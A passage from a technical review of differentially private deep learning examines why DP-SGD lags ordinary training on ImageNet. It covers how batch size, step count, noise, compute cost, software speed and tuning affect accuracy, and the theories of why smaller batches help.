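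But why doesn't the extra noise in a large network always outweigh its advantages? A short calculation shows what matters besides the length of the noise. Suppose an update uses the true gradient g plus noise with standard deviation s on each weight. For a small learning rate λ, the expected change in the loss is approximately

−λ‖g‖² + ½λ²(gᵀHg + s² · tr H)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves, and tr H is the sum of the curvature over all directions. The noise appears only in the last term. A weight that the loss barely depends on has almost no curvature, so noise on it does almost no harm. Adding a million such weights would make the noise vector much longer without making the model much worse.

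Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, proved a version of this for convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys to get stuck in. In the worst case, the error due to privacy grows with √p. To find when it doesn't, they look at how much of the gradient remains after removing its k most important directions. If the greatest remaining length, Gₖ, falls at least as fast as G₀/kᶜ for some c above ½, the error is at most proportional to

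(√ln(1/δ) / (εN))^(2c/(1+2c))

The result does not depend on the number of weights. The proof chooses k, the number of gradient directions to include, by balancing two sources of error. The noise grows in proportion to √k, while the part of the gradient left out has length at most G₀/kᶜ. The best k depends on ε, δ and N but not on the size of the model, provided the model has at least k weights.

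Li and colleagues confirmed the effect in a synthetic problem where the gradients had some component in every direction. The error grew with the number of dimensions when all directions mattered equally, but stayed almost constant when their importance fell off quickly. They also found that a few directions account for most of the gradient when fine-tuning large language models, which fits with evidence that larger models often do better in private fine-tuning. Kurakin and colleagues had suggested the same explanation for why language models seemed to behave differently from image models.

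If image gradients are also concentrated, both sides of the dispute could be right. Enlarging a network adds noise to every new weight, but much of that noise falls in directions that hardly affect the loss. The larger network can then perform better if it learns more from each update and gets enough good updates. With short training or very noisy gradients, even a little extra harmful noise could cancel that benefit. The low effective ranks that Shanmugam and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 support this account.

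The theory does not directly apply to ImageNet training, because deep networks have non-convex losses and the theorem assumes at least about N² steps, which is over a trillion for ImageNet. Noise in unimportant directions can also do harm indirectly, as in BERT, where it made the weights larger and their gradients smaller.

The evidence from ImageNet is mixed. The record was set with NF-ResNet-50, but the much smaller WRN-16-4 came within about a point of it in 2025, with a different optimiser. Shanmugam and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show that such comparisons can depend on the batch size and optimiser. With DP-SGD, the much larger WRN-28-10 beat WRN-16-4 by 44.1% to 39.4% at a batch size of 512, but lost by 34.0% to 39.3% at 4,096. With DP-Muon, it won at 4,096 by 54.9% to 48.7%.

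## When does a larger batch stop helping, and what does it cost?

In private ImageNet training from scratch at ε = 8, a batch of about 30,000 images is already close to the size beyond which larger batches stop helping. Published experiments can seem to give very different values for this limit because they hold different things fixed as the batch grows.

| What stays fixed | What changes as the batch grows | What the comparison measures |
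|---|---|---|
| ε and the number of epochs | Fewer updates, with less noise in each | The best way to spend a fixed amount of computation |
| ε, with the number of steps tuned for each batch size | Often more computation | The best accuracy at each batch size, whatever it costs |
| Effective noise and the number of steps | More computation, and a smaller ε | The effect of averaging over more images |

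When the effective noise and the number of steps are fixed, accuracy stays about the same or falls slightly as the batch grows. The other two comparisons show whether a larger batch is worth using at a given ε.

### The same number of epochs

With ε and the number of epochs fixed, accuracy tends to rise and then fall as batch size grows. Quadrupling the batch size cuts the number of updates to a quarter and, by the formula for η, halves the effective noise.

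An early experiment covered the rising part of this curve. *Three Tools for Practical Differential Privacy* (van der Veen et al., 2018) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs at ε = 20. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 1,024 raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.9%, but only when the learning rate was also made eight times larger. With the original learning rate, accuracy fell to 47.2%. The larger batch allowed only an eighth as many updates, so each one had to change the weights more.

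Kurakin and colleagues covered a much wider range on ImageNet. They pre-trained ResNet-18 on Places365, a public collection of 1.8 million photographs of landscapes and buildings, and then fine-tuned it privately on ImageNet at ε = 10. They froze the input layer and the first three of the network's four groups of layers, and trained only the last group and the classifier. They tuned the learning rate separately for every entry in the table.

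| Batch size | 10 epochs | 40 epochs | 70 epochs | Updates in 70 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 32.5% | 38.9% | 40.7% | 21,900 |
| 16,384 | 39.6% | 44.0% | 45.0% | 5,500 |
| 65,536 | 33.0% | 44.9% | 47.9% | 1,370 |
| 262,144 | 18.6% | 36.4% | 41.7% | 340 |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3% | 17.0% | 18.4% | 86 |

Pre-training raised some of these accuracies above the from-scratch record of 39.2%, so the pattern is what matters here. The largest batches made too few updates. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that 70 epochs was too short for them, and the table supports this. The best batch size rose from 16,384 at ten epochs to 65,536 at 40, and both runs made about 780 updates.

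Some pairs of runs in the table have the same ε and number of updates but different batch sizes, so comparing them shows the effect of a larger batch when the number of updates doesn't fall.

| Updates | Smaller batch | Batch four times larger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,130 | 32.5% | 44.0% | +11.5 |
| 780 | 39.6% | 44.9% | +5.3 |
| 195 | 33.0% | 36.4% | +3.4 |
| 49 | 18.6% | 17.0% | −1.6 |

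The gain shrinks from row to row, as expected from the privacy wall. In the first row, the formula gives a σ of 0.11 for the smaller batch and 0.43 for the larger one. Both are far below 2, so a larger batch reduces the noise a lot. In the last row, the values are 0.87 and 3.5, so a larger batch reduces it much less. The number of updates also falls from row to row, and with only 49 updates the noise may hardly matter.

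Training from scratch needs more updates than fine-tuning. In another set of runs, Kurakin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from random weights with a very small, constant effective noise. Accuracy was about 57% with 12,500 updates, 35–40% with 3,100 and 6–10% with 780, and batch size made little difference. Noise can't explain a drop that large, because every update had the same small amount.

By contrast, a model with little to learn can train with very few updates. When Kurakin and colleagues froze everything except the final classifier, accuracy after 70 epochs was between 36.9% and 38.1% for batches of 4,096 to 262,144. It fell only to 34.7% with a batch of about a million images and 86 updates. But without privacy, this model could reach only 41.7%, compared with 66.7% when the last group of layers was also trainable.

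### Tuning the number of steps

Larger batches look better when researchers choose the number of updates separately for each batch size. De and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. They first fixed the batch size at 4,096 and varied σ, which changed the number of updates. Accuracy peaked at a σ of about 3, which allowed about 2,500 updates. Accuracy on the training images also peaked there, so overfitting doesn't explain why longer runs did worse.

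They then repeated the search for batch sizes from 256 to 16,384. The best number of epochs was roughly constant for the smaller batches but grew in proportion to batch size for the larger ones, because there the best number of updates was roughly constant. Accuracy rose throughout the range, by about eight points in total.

Those gains required a lot of computation. In their final CIFAR-10 runs at ε = 8, De and colleagues made 2,468 updates with batches of 4,096, which is about 200 epochs. With batches of 16,384, they made 2,000 updates, or about 655 epochs. They recommend a batch size of about 2,048 on this dataset when computation is limited.

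The best number of updates also depends on the privacy budget. With batches of 4,096, De and colleagues used 875 updates at ε = 1 and 2,468 at ε = 8. They describe the relationship as roughly linear, but they used less than three times as many updates when ε was eight times larger.

On ImageNet, they simply chose σ to keep the number of updates within their computing limit. Sander and colleagues later tested other combinations of steps and batch size in simulations that needed less compute because the batches and noise were 64 times smaller. They held σ at the equivalent of 2.5 and chose each batch size so that η, and therefore ε at full size, stayed about the same.

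| Steps | Full-size batch | Epochs | Learning rate | Simulated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 48,384 | 340 | 64 | −6.2 points |
| 18,000 | 32,768 | 460 | 32 | +1.3 points |
| 72,000 | 16,384 | 920 | 8 | (baseline) |
| 288,000 | 8,192 | 1,840 | 2 | −1.9 points |

The best combination became the record run, which gained three points over the 72,000-step run at full size.

The larger batch took half as many epochs here, which seems to contradict De and colleagues' finding that larger batches need more epochs. The likely reason is that 72,000 steps was too many to begin with. Once the number of steps is about right, increasing the batch size further adds computation.

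Less noise per update doesn't fully explain the three-point gain. The 18,000-step run had half the effective noise, but its learning rate was four times higher, so each update added twice as much noise to the weights. Over the whole run, the noise added up to the same total as in the longer run. Weight averaging is one possible explanation. Both runs averaged the weights over roughly the last 1,000 updates, which is 5.6% of the shorter run but 1.4% of the longer one, so averaging may have removed more of the noise in the shorter run. The larger steps may also have helped directly. Each accuracy comes from a single run.

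### Beyond 32,768 images

An even larger batch would have helped the record run only slightly. The table lists approximate σ values for 18,000 steps at the same privacy level, calculated with Rényi differential privacy.

| Batch size | σ | Effective noise (σ/B) | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.000109 | 115 |
| 16,384 | 1.4 | 0.000085 | 230 |
| 32,768 | 2.5 | 0.000076 | 460 |
| 65,536 | 4.8 | 0.000074 | 920 |
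| 131,072 | 9.6 | 0.000073 | 1,840 |

Doubling the batch from 32,768 to 65,536 would double the computation and reduce the noise by about 3%. The next doubling would reduce it by about 1%.

Based on the table, a run of 18,000 steps with batches of 16,384 would need half the computation of the record run, and its noise would be only about 11% higher. Sander and colleagues changed the batch size and the number of steps together, so their results don't show how much accuracy the shorter run would lose.

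### The cost of a full run

The best private runs took about five and ten times as many epochs as ordinary training. The difference in computation was even larger, because the private runs also averaged each image's gradient over several randomly altered copies of the image, and each extra copy adds computation.

| Training | Updates | Epochs | Copies of each image | Total copies processed | Top-1 accuracy |
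|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 112,600 | 90 | 1 | 0.12 billion | 75.3% |
| Private, B = 32,768 | 4,700 | 120 | 4 | 0.6 billion | 24.6% |
| Private, B = 16,384 | 71,589 | 920 | 4 | 4.7 billion | 32.4% |
| Private, B = 16,384 | 72,000 | 920 | 8 | 9.4 billion | 36.1% |
| Private, B = 32,768 | 18,000 | 460 | 8 | 4.7 billion | 39.2% |

The record run processed about 40 times as many image copies as ordinary training. It ran for half as many epochs as De and colleagues' 32.4% run but used twice as many copies of each image, so both runs processed about the same number.

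The 24.6% result is the DP-SGD baseline from Shanmugam and colleagues. That run processed about an eighth as many copies as the record run and scored 15 points lower. Some of that difference may come from other settings, but in Sander and colleagues' simulations, performance also dropped steeply when the number of steps fell from 18,000 to 9,000.

Sander and colleagues report that reproducing De and colleagues' run took four days on 32 A100 data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Ordinary training takes a few hours on the same hardware.

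No single processor can hold a batch of 32,768 images. Kurakin and colleagues note that one accelerator typically fits 64 or 128 images when training ResNet-50, so processing all of ImageNet at once would take more than 9,000 accelerators. Researchers use gradient accumulation instead. The program splits the batch into pieces that fit in memory, clips each example's gradient and adds the results to a running total. It updates the weights only after the last piece. With 32 GPUs holding 128 images each, a batch of 32,768 takes eight rounds.

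Gradient accumulation gives the same update and the same ε as processing the whole batch at once, provided the total noise is the same. De and colleagues add part of the noise in each round, scaled so that the parts combine to the required amount. Accumulation lets a large batch fit in memory but doesn't reduce computation, because the program still has to process every image.

### Faster software

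Computing a separate gradient for each image also makes private training slower per image. Kurakin and colleagues estimate that an efficient program should take about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, because it can use two backward passes through the network instead of one. The first measures the length of each gradient, and the second adds up the clipped gradients. Their code achieved this for ResNet-50 but not for ResNet-18. De and colleagues measured a slowdown of about nine times for NF-ResNet-50 on Google's TPUv3 chips.

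How much slower private training runs depends heavily on the software. In *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024) tested Opacus, a widely used PyTorch library for private training. It was 2.6 to 3.2 times slower than ordinary training for vision transformers and four to eight times slower for ResNets. Most of the extra time went into the backward pass, which took 681 milliseconds instead of 164 in one test.

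Private training also needed more memory. For one mid-sized transformer, an A100 could hold 268 images at a time in ordinary training but only 35 with Opacus. Ghost clipping raised this to 257 and roughly halved the overhead. It computes the length of each example's gradient without storing the gradient, then weights each example's loss to have the same effect as clipping.

The fastest private implementation that Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues tested was written in JAX, another framework for numerical computing. It used proper Poisson sampling and was only about 1.2 times slower than non-private training in PyTorch, but JAX may be faster than PyTorch even without privacy.

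*JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) compared private and ordinary training within JAX. Private training ran at 62–75% of the ordinary speed for transformers and 41–50% for convolutional networks, the type used for the ImageNet record. Opacus ran at 10–17% for convolutional networks. These tests used synthetic data on a single consumer graphics card, so the ratios could differ on a large cluster.

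For convolutional networks, private training still takes at least twice as long per image in these tests, which is no better than Kurakin and colleagues' code in 2022. Good software can avoid a ninefold slowdown, but the extra epochs and image copies still have to be processed. With 40 times as many copies and half the speed, a run like the record one would take about 80 times as much computing time as ordinary training.

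Using more GPUs shortens training time but does not lower its cost. On 80 GPUs, Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues got 69% of the ideal speed-up for private training and 53% for non-private training, which spends a larger share of its time on communication between machines.

### How much of the gap is due to poor tuning?

A full-size run takes four days on 32 GPUs, or 128 GPU-days. Trying all 150 of Sander and colleagues' combinations of learning rate and momentum settings at full size would have taken about 600 days on the same GPUs. Each of their simulations took less than a day on one GPU.

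De and colleagues lost accuracy because they could not tune their settings. Sander and colleagues reproduced the method with the same batch size, noise and number of steps, and better settings raised its accuracy from 30.2% to 36.1%. In the simulations with the smallest batches, about one point came from the learning rate, one from weight averaging and three from the altered copies of each image. Changing the batch size and number of steps added another three points, so tuning recovered nine points of a 45-point gap in total.

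There is probably more to gain, since this search was limited too. Sander and colleagues tried only four step counts, and they set the learning rate for each by a rule instead of tuning it. The steep loss at 9,000 steps could partly reflect a learning rate that was too high. The best number of steps may also be one they didn't test between 18,000 and 72,000.

Further tuning is unlikely to close most of the gap. On CIFAR-10, where De and colleagues could search settings thoroughly, private training at ε = 8 was still about 14 points behind ordinary training. More computation alone wouldn't help much either, because increasing the batch size beyond 32,768 images barely reduces the noise. A reasonable guess is that better-tuned runs of the same kind would recover a few points of the remaining 36-point gap on ImageNet, and perhaps as many as ten.

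Tuning could matter more for methods that researchers have barely tried at full size. In simulations, Sander and colleagues found that DP-SGD without momentum beat private versions of Adam for every network they tested. But Hudişteanu and colleagues got their near-record result with an optimiser based on Adam.

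## Why do smaller batches win when the added noise is the same?

Smaller batches probably do better because they give rougher estimates of the gradient, and some of that randomness helps the network train. Non-private training shows a similar effect. But the explanation is unproved for private training, and experiments on language models fit it poorly.

### The drop on ImageNet

Sander and colleagues found this effect while looking for a way to tune private training with less compute. They trained NF-ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 72,000 steps at different batch sizes, scaling σ in proportion to batch size so that the averaged gradient contained the same amount of added noise. Accuracy fell nearly linearly with the logarithm of the batch size, and the same happened with other numbers of steps. *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* (Sander, Yu and colleagues, 2024)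 reports the drop as 10 points between batches of 128 and 16,384, or about 1.4 points for each of the seven doublings.

CIFAR-10 behaved differently. WRN-16-4, trained for 2,500 steps, had almost the same accuracy at every batch size, and this held at several noise levels.

Sander and colleagues had expected the CIFAR-10 result on both datasets. The Gaussian noise is the same in every run, and only the number of clipped gradients in the average changes. A larger batch makes that average more accurate, so it should help if it has any effect. Theory for convex problems predicted no change, because a 2014 bound by Bassily and colleagues on the error of private training does not depend on batch size when the noise and the number of steps are fixed. The bound also implies that the best learning rate is the same at every batch size, and the search did find the same best settings for batches of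 128, 256, 512 and 1,024.

The drop matters because private training can't use the small batches. At this effective noise, a batch of 128 provides almost no privacy. A batch of 16,384 allows an ε of 8 but lowers accuracy by about ten points, more than a quarter of the 36-point gap between private and ordinary training.

Sander and colleagues could still use small-batch trial runs for tuning, because the drop affected good and bad settings alike. Their improved settings added 5.6 points with batches of 128, 5.9 with 1,024 and 6.7 with 16,384, including a small gain from testing on several altered copies of each image.

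### Sampling noise in ordinary training

Sander and colleagues suggest that small batches do better because of sampling noise, the randomness from using a few examples instead of the whole dataset. Researchers had already seen small batches do better in ordinary training. Keskar and colleagues argued in 2016 that large batches tend to end in sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply, while small batches tend to end in flat ones. Flat minima usually do better on new data, because the loss on new examples is a slightly shifted version of the loss on the training examples. In 2020, Smith, Elsen and De found that small batches beat large ones even when both took the same number of steps.

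*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) recommends small batches for ordinary training partly because they allow more updates for the same amount of computation. That advantage doesn't apply in the ImageNet comparison, where every run made 72,000 updates and the larger batches used more computation.

A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers usually trace SGD's implicit bias to two properties of its sampling noise. The noise is always a combination of the gradients of individual examples, so on ImageNet it spans at most 1.28 million of ResNet-50's 25 million dimensions. It also disappears if the model fits every example perfectly, because all the gradients are then zero. The noise added in DP-SGD has neither property, because it points in every direction and stays the same size throughout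 training.

The added noise is also much longer than the sampling noise. With C = 1, the typical length of the sampling noise is at most 0.088 for a batch of 128 and 0.008 for a batch of 16,384, while the added noise has length 0.76 for both. Moving to the larger batch therefore removes at most 1.3% of the total noise variance, yet accuracy falls by ten points. Gaponov and colleagues calculated that the added noise in their own runs was 37 to 103 times as long as the upper limit on the sampling noise for image classification, and 26 to 192 times as long for text.

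Sampling noise this small could still matter if it is concentrated in a few important directions. Suppose it all lay in 1,000 directions. The added noise would have a length of only 0.005 in those directions. The sampling noise there could be up to 18 times as long as the added noise with a batch of 128, but only up to 1.6 times as long with a batch of 16,384. The low effective ranks that Shanmugam and colleagues measured suggest that gradients are concentrated in this way.

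### Noisy-SGD on ImageNet

DP-SGD differs from SGD in both clipping and noise, so either might cause the drop. *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus, 2024) tested this with Noisy-SGD, which keeps the noise but leaves out the clipping.

They trained the same network for the same 72,000 steps, with a constant learning rate of 0.5 and no momentum. They set σ/B to 6·10⁻⁴ at every batch size, four times the value in the DP-SGD runs. Small batches again did better than large ones. The network has 25 million weights, so the noise vector has a length of about 3. With batches of 128, it was longer than the gradient throughout training. The advantage of small batches therefore does not depend on clipping, and it persists even when the noise is longer than the gradient.

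This shows that the drop can occur without clipping, but clipping could still make it steeper or shallower in DP-SGD. For a given set of weights, the clipping bias is the same at every batch size, so it isn't an obvious cause. But clipping also changes the sampling noise, because it limits how far one unusual example can move the average. Without that limit, the sampling noise in Noisy-SGD could be much larger than in DP-SGD, and so could the benefit from that noise. A fair test would compare how steep the drop is in the two methods at the same noise level, with the learning rate tuned for each.

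The two experiments used very different learning rates. The DP-SGD runs used 4 or 8, so each update added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0006 or 0.0012 to every weight. In Noisy-SGD the standard deviation was 0.0003, so each update added less noise to the weights even though the effective noise was four times as high. Using a single learning rate may also have exaggerated the drop, since larger batches can often use a higher rate in ordinary training.

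Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus also conclude that the signal-to-noise ratio was higher without clipping, because the gradient in Noisy-SGD grew during training, while the averaged gradient in DP-SGD can never be longer than 1. Their measurements don't prove this, since the ratio stayed below 1 in Noisy-SGD and could be as high as 1.3 in DP-SGD at the same batch settings. But it is likely, because real DP-SGD gradients are probably well short of that limit.

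### The theory for least squares

The same paper analyses two simple models to see why the benefit of sampling noise might persist when more noise is added. One is linear least squares, which fits a weighted sum of the features to the labels. The paper treats training as a continuous random process instead of a series of steps.

With more examples than weights, no solution fits all the data perfectly, so the sampling noise never disappears. The weights end up fluctuating around the best solution with covariance

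½λr² · I + ½τ² · (XᵀX)⁻¹

Here λ is the learning rate, r is the typical size of the remaining errors, τ is the strength of the added noise, and X is the table of features divided by the square root of the number of examples. The paper prints ¼ instead of ½ in the second term, which is probably a typo and doesn't affect the argument. Sampling noise spreads the weights equally in all directions, while added noise spreads them most in directions where the features vary little, because the data hardly pull the weights back there. The average of the weights stays at the best solution under both kinds of noise.

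With more weights than examples, many solutions fit perfectly. Starting from zero, both SGD and full-batch gradient descent reach the one with the smallest length. Constant added noise would stop the weights from settling, so the analysis lets the noise shrink along with the errors. Under that assumption, the expected squared distance between the weights with and without added noise is at most

λpτ² · ∫ L dt

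where p is the number of weights and the integral adds up the loss L over the whole run. The two runs therefore stay close if the noise is weak or the loss falls quickly. For a network with 25 million weights, the factor p would make this limit very loose.

In least squares, SGD and full-batch gradient descent reach the same solution, so this case can't explain why small batches win. It shows only that added noise need not change the solution much.

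### The theory for diagonal networks

The other model, a diagonal linear network, does have an implicit bias. Like the first model, it predicts a weighted sum of features, but it builds each coefficient from two weights, as β = u² − v². All the weights start at the same small value, α. Because of the squares, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the weight itself, so weights that start near zero barely move unless the data keep pushing them in one direction.

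The starting value α therefore determines which of the many perfect fits the network finds. With a large α, the network spreads the coefficients over many features, while a small α leads it to a sparse solution, in which most coefficients are close to zero. The sparse solution predicts new data better if only a few features matter.

Pesme and colleagues showed in 2021 that SGD behaves like full-batch descent from a smaller starting value. Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus extend this to Noisy-SGD and find that added noise shrinks the effective starting value further:

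α_eff = α · exp(−2λ(k + τ²) · ∫ L dt)

Here k is the average squared value of the feature over the training examples. The k term comes from sampling noise and the τ² term from added noise. Full-batch descent without added noise has neither term, so its starting value stays at α.

The shrinking comes from noise that multiplies the weights. If a weight rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, it ends at 99% of its original size. Many such changes, equally likely to go up or down, gradually shrink a typical weight.

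Added noise can also cancel this benefit, because it pushes the weights in directions that no combination of training examples would produce. The network then no longer finds exactly the solution that α_eff would give. The paper proves an upper bound on the distance from that solution, and this bound grows with τ. More noise thus gives a smaller effective starting value but a larger disturbance, and the theory doesn't establish which effect is stronger in general.

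In the paper's simulations, the smaller starting value gave better results. The simulations used 40 examples with 100 features, only five of which affected the labels. Starting from α = 0.1 with τ = 0.5, SGD came closer to the true sparse solution than full-batch descent did, and Noisy-SGD came closer still. Increasing the noise brought Noisy-SGD even closer. The pattern was the same starting from α = 0.01.

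### Does the theory describe private training?

In the theory, the noise vanishes as the loss approaches zero. Private training can't allow this with a fixed clipping norm, because ε grows without limit as σ shrinks. Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus acknowledge this problem, but they used vanishing noise because constant noise makes a diagonal network diverge. They suggest shrinking the clipping norm together with the noise, which would keep σ constant and preserve the privacy guarantee, but they did not analyse that version.

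Another difference is that the noise in their diagonal network is proportional to each weight, while DP-SGD adds noise of the same scale to every weight. The shrinking depends on this proportionality. Constant noise would keep pushing small weights away from zero, which could make the solution less sparse.

The simulated noise was also weak compared with the noise in private training. The features have an average squared value of about 1, so k is about 1. With τ² at 0.25, sampling noise had about four times the variance of the added noise. In DP-SGD on ImageNet with batches of 128, the added noise has at least 74 times the variance of the sampling noise.

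The theory also fits the shape of the decline poorly. With batches of B examples, the variance of the sampling noise is proportional to 1/B, so the k term should become roughly k/B. Most of its effect would then be gone by a batch size of 128, and further doublings should hardly matter. But on ImageNet, each doubling up to 16,384 produced about the same decline.

Implicit bias concerns which solution a training method reaches among those that fit the training data. Private ImageNet models never fit the data that closely, because constant noise keeps moving the weights and training stops when the privacy budget runs out. Small batches might instead help these models learn faster, which would be a different benefit from implicit bias.

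### Evidence from language models

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, found the same effect while testing their method's assumption that batch size makes no difference once the effective noise is fixed. They trained BertTiny, a 4.5-million-weight version of BERT, for 128,000 steps with batches of 128 to 8,192, and averaged three runs for each setting.

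Larger batches did better at the lowest effective noise, about 10⁻⁶, though there was little difference between 2,048 and 8,192. Smaller batches did better at about 3·10⁻⁵, and their advantage was greatest at about 10⁻³. The ImageNet runs had an effective noise of 1.5·10⁻⁴, which is between the two higher levels.

McKenna and colleagues then ruled out several explanations. Trying four learning rates at the middle noise level didn't change the result. Neither did a separate program that trained a different kind of language model, which makes a software bug unlikely. They also measured how well the finished models predicted missing words in a million examples from the training set:

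| Batch size | Loss on training text | Accuracy on training text |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.59 | 43.6% |
| 512 | 3.97 | 37.3% |
| 2,048 | 4.01 | 37.6% |
| 8,192 | 4.06 | 36.7% |

The run with the largest batch processed 64 times as many examples as the run with the smallest, but still did worse on the training text. If small batches helped only by finding solutions that generalise better, they would have an advantage only on new text. So small batches led to better optimisation, at least in this experiment.

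The usual explanation also fits poorly with how the advantage of small batches depends on the added noise. If small batches win because their sampling noise provides useful randomness, their advantage should be largest when there is little other noise. McKenna and colleagues found the opposite and say they have no good explanation.

Noise level would, however, explain some results that seem to contradict the ImageNet drop. Kurakin and colleagues saw almost no change in ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet between batches of 1,024 and 65,536, but their effective noise was only 2.7·10⁻⁶. Sander, Yu and colleagues trained a model to caption 233 million images, using batches of up to 1.3 million, and the loss followed the same path at every batch size. Low noise may be the reason, since their effective noise was 5.6·10⁻⁷, about 270 times lower than in the ImageNet runs that showed the drop. They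 instead took the result as a sign that captioning tolerates very large batches unusually well.

Noise level doesn't fully explain when smaller batches win either. The CIFAR-10 runs were noisy, yet batch size hardly mattered, perhaps because the runs lasted only 2,500 steps and the advantage needs time to appear. With BertLarge (335 million weights), smaller batches won only at the highest noise level, but the curves at the middle level suggested that they might have pulled ahead in a longer run.

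### Flat regions and added noise

Small batches may lead to flatter parts of the loss, where added noise does less damage. This explanation fits more of the evidence. The harm from noise in one update is roughly proportional to the total curvature of the loss, so a flatter region would improve the loss on both training data and new data. The advantage would also grow with the noise, as it did for BertTiny.

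The support for this idea is indirect. *DPlis* (2021) suggests that training accuracy on CIFAR-10 can decline during a private run because SGD moves towards regions that eventually become too sharp to tolerate the noise. Its remedy, averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, led DP-SGD to flatter regions. *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* (Hussain and Fang, 2025) cites evidence from ordinary training that smaller batches give lower sharpness, meaning the curvature in the steepest direction. It also cites Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), who found that adding simple random noise to full-batch descent doesn't reproduce the behaviour of small batches. That would explain why the noise in DP-SGD can't replace the sampling noise that large batches lose.

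Researchers disagree about what private training does to sharpness. Hussain and Fang measured it in a small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ε between 16 and 64. Private training usually gave flatter solutions than ordinary training, while earlier studies had reported sharper ones. They suggest that noise slows training, so sharpness might reach the level seen in ordinary training if the run were longer. All their runs used the full batch, so they don't show how batch size affects sharpness under privacy. Measuring sharpness in private ImageNet runs with different batch sizes would test this more directly.

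If a lack of flatness explains the gap, training could aim for flatness directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation does this by reducing the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. Hussain and Fang note that it can use more of the privacy budget and more computation, because finding that highest loss takes another gradient. Researchers have tried it mainly in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model. *DP-FedPGN* (2025) reports that an earlier sharpness-aware method did not fully make up for the accuracy lost to noise, and proposes penalising large gradients instead. Neither result shows whether such methods would recover the ten points on ImageNet.

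Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus propose using optimisers designed for large batches in non-private training. This makes sense if smaller batches do better in private and non-private training for the same reason, which the language-model results put in doubt.

### Can sampling noise be both harmful and useful?

Räisä and colleagues treat sampling noise as purely harmful because it adds variance to the gradient. Their result and the ImageNet drop can both be true, because the variance measures only how far one noisy gradient is likely to be from the true gradient at the current weights. Over thousands of updates, less accurate gradients can lead to better weights.

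Räisä and colleagues connect variance to training through a convergence bound by Bu and colleagues, which generally improves with larger batches. But that bound concerns how small the gradient becomes. A small gradient means training has nearly stopped making progress, which can happen at a good or bad solution. Räisä and colleagues also acknowledge that sampling noise often helps ordinary training to generalise.

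The two results also hold different things fixed, ε in one and the added noise in the other. At a given ε, a larger batch can reduce the noise, and below the privacy wall this outweighs a loss of 1.4 points per doubling. Above the wall, the loss could outweigh the benefit of less noise. Doubling the record run's batch would reduce the noise by only about 3%, so accuracy would probably fall if the trend on ImageNet continues that far. Halving the batch would add 11% more noise but might gain back about 1.4 points, so the run could come close to the record with less compute.

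The advice changes again when the number of epochs is fixed, because smaller batches then mean more steps. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) points out that choosing a batch size by the noise in a single step fails here. It recommends considering the noise accumulated over the whole run, which is proportional to the noise per step times the square root of the number of steps, and making sure the model has enough steps to learn.

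## What narrows the gap without more private data?

Public pre-training narrows the gap most. A network pre-trained without privacy on billions of other labelled images can be trained privately on ImageNet and score within two points of non-private training. For networks that start from random weights, better training methods have added only a few points at a time on ImageNet, though they added far more on CIFAR-10.

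### Five changes on CIFAR-10

De and colleagues started with WRN-40-4, a 40-layer network, without normalisation layers and added one change at a time. They trained it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8, tuned the learning rate and noise level, and measured accuracy on 5,000 held-out images.

| Change | Validation accuracy | Gain | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with batches of 256 | 50.8% | | 51.2% |
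| Group normalisation | 66.3% | +15.5 | 67.9% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% | +3.7 | 73.4% |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% | +1.2 | 74.7% |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% | +7.2 | 79.4% |
| Weight averaging | 79.7% | +1.3 | 81.5% |

The total gain of 29 points is large partly because the starting point was weak. Deep networks without normalisation are hard to train even without privacy, and an earlier private network had already reached 71.7% on CIFAR-10's test images at a similar ε. The gain from each change also depends on the order in which the changes were added, since each one builds on those above it.

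Training accuracy in the table is at most about four points above validation accuracy. These networks therefore do badly mainly because they learn too little from the training images, not because they memorise them. That explains why De and colleagues looked for methods that speed up learning, and why dropout and weight decay, which reduce memorisation in ordinary networks, lowered accuracy on both training and validation images.

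Group normalisation helps a deep network start learning. Each block of a residual network computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. Without normalisation, these corrections can add up over 40 layers until the signals are badly scaled. Group normalisation splits one image's signals in each layer into 16 groups and rescales each group. Deep networks lose much of the benefit unless it rescales the correction before the block adds it to the input. A slow start probably hurts private training more because the privacy budget allows only a few thousand updates.

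Weight standardisation rescales the weights instead of the signals. It shifts the weights feeding each output of a layer to an average of zero and scales them to a fixed spread. The signals then keep a steady scale even if the added noise makes the stored weights larger. The gain of 1.2 points is the least certain of the five because it is about the same size as the variation between runs.

### Averaging over altered copies

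Ordinary image training crops or mirrors each image at random, so the network rarely sees the same picture twice. When De and colleagues trained privately with one altered copy per image, the results got worse, even on the training images. They think the random changes make the gradients more variable, so the network needs more updates than the privacy budget allows.

Using several copies reduces that variation, but treating each copy as a separate example would make the privacy cost grow with the number of copies. Their solution, augmentation multiplicity, averages the gradients of an image's K copies before clipping:

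clip( (1/K) · Σⱼ gᵢⱼ )

Here gᵢⱼ is the gradient for copy j of image i. Each image still adds a vector of length at most C to the sum, however many copies there are, so the same noise gives the same ε.

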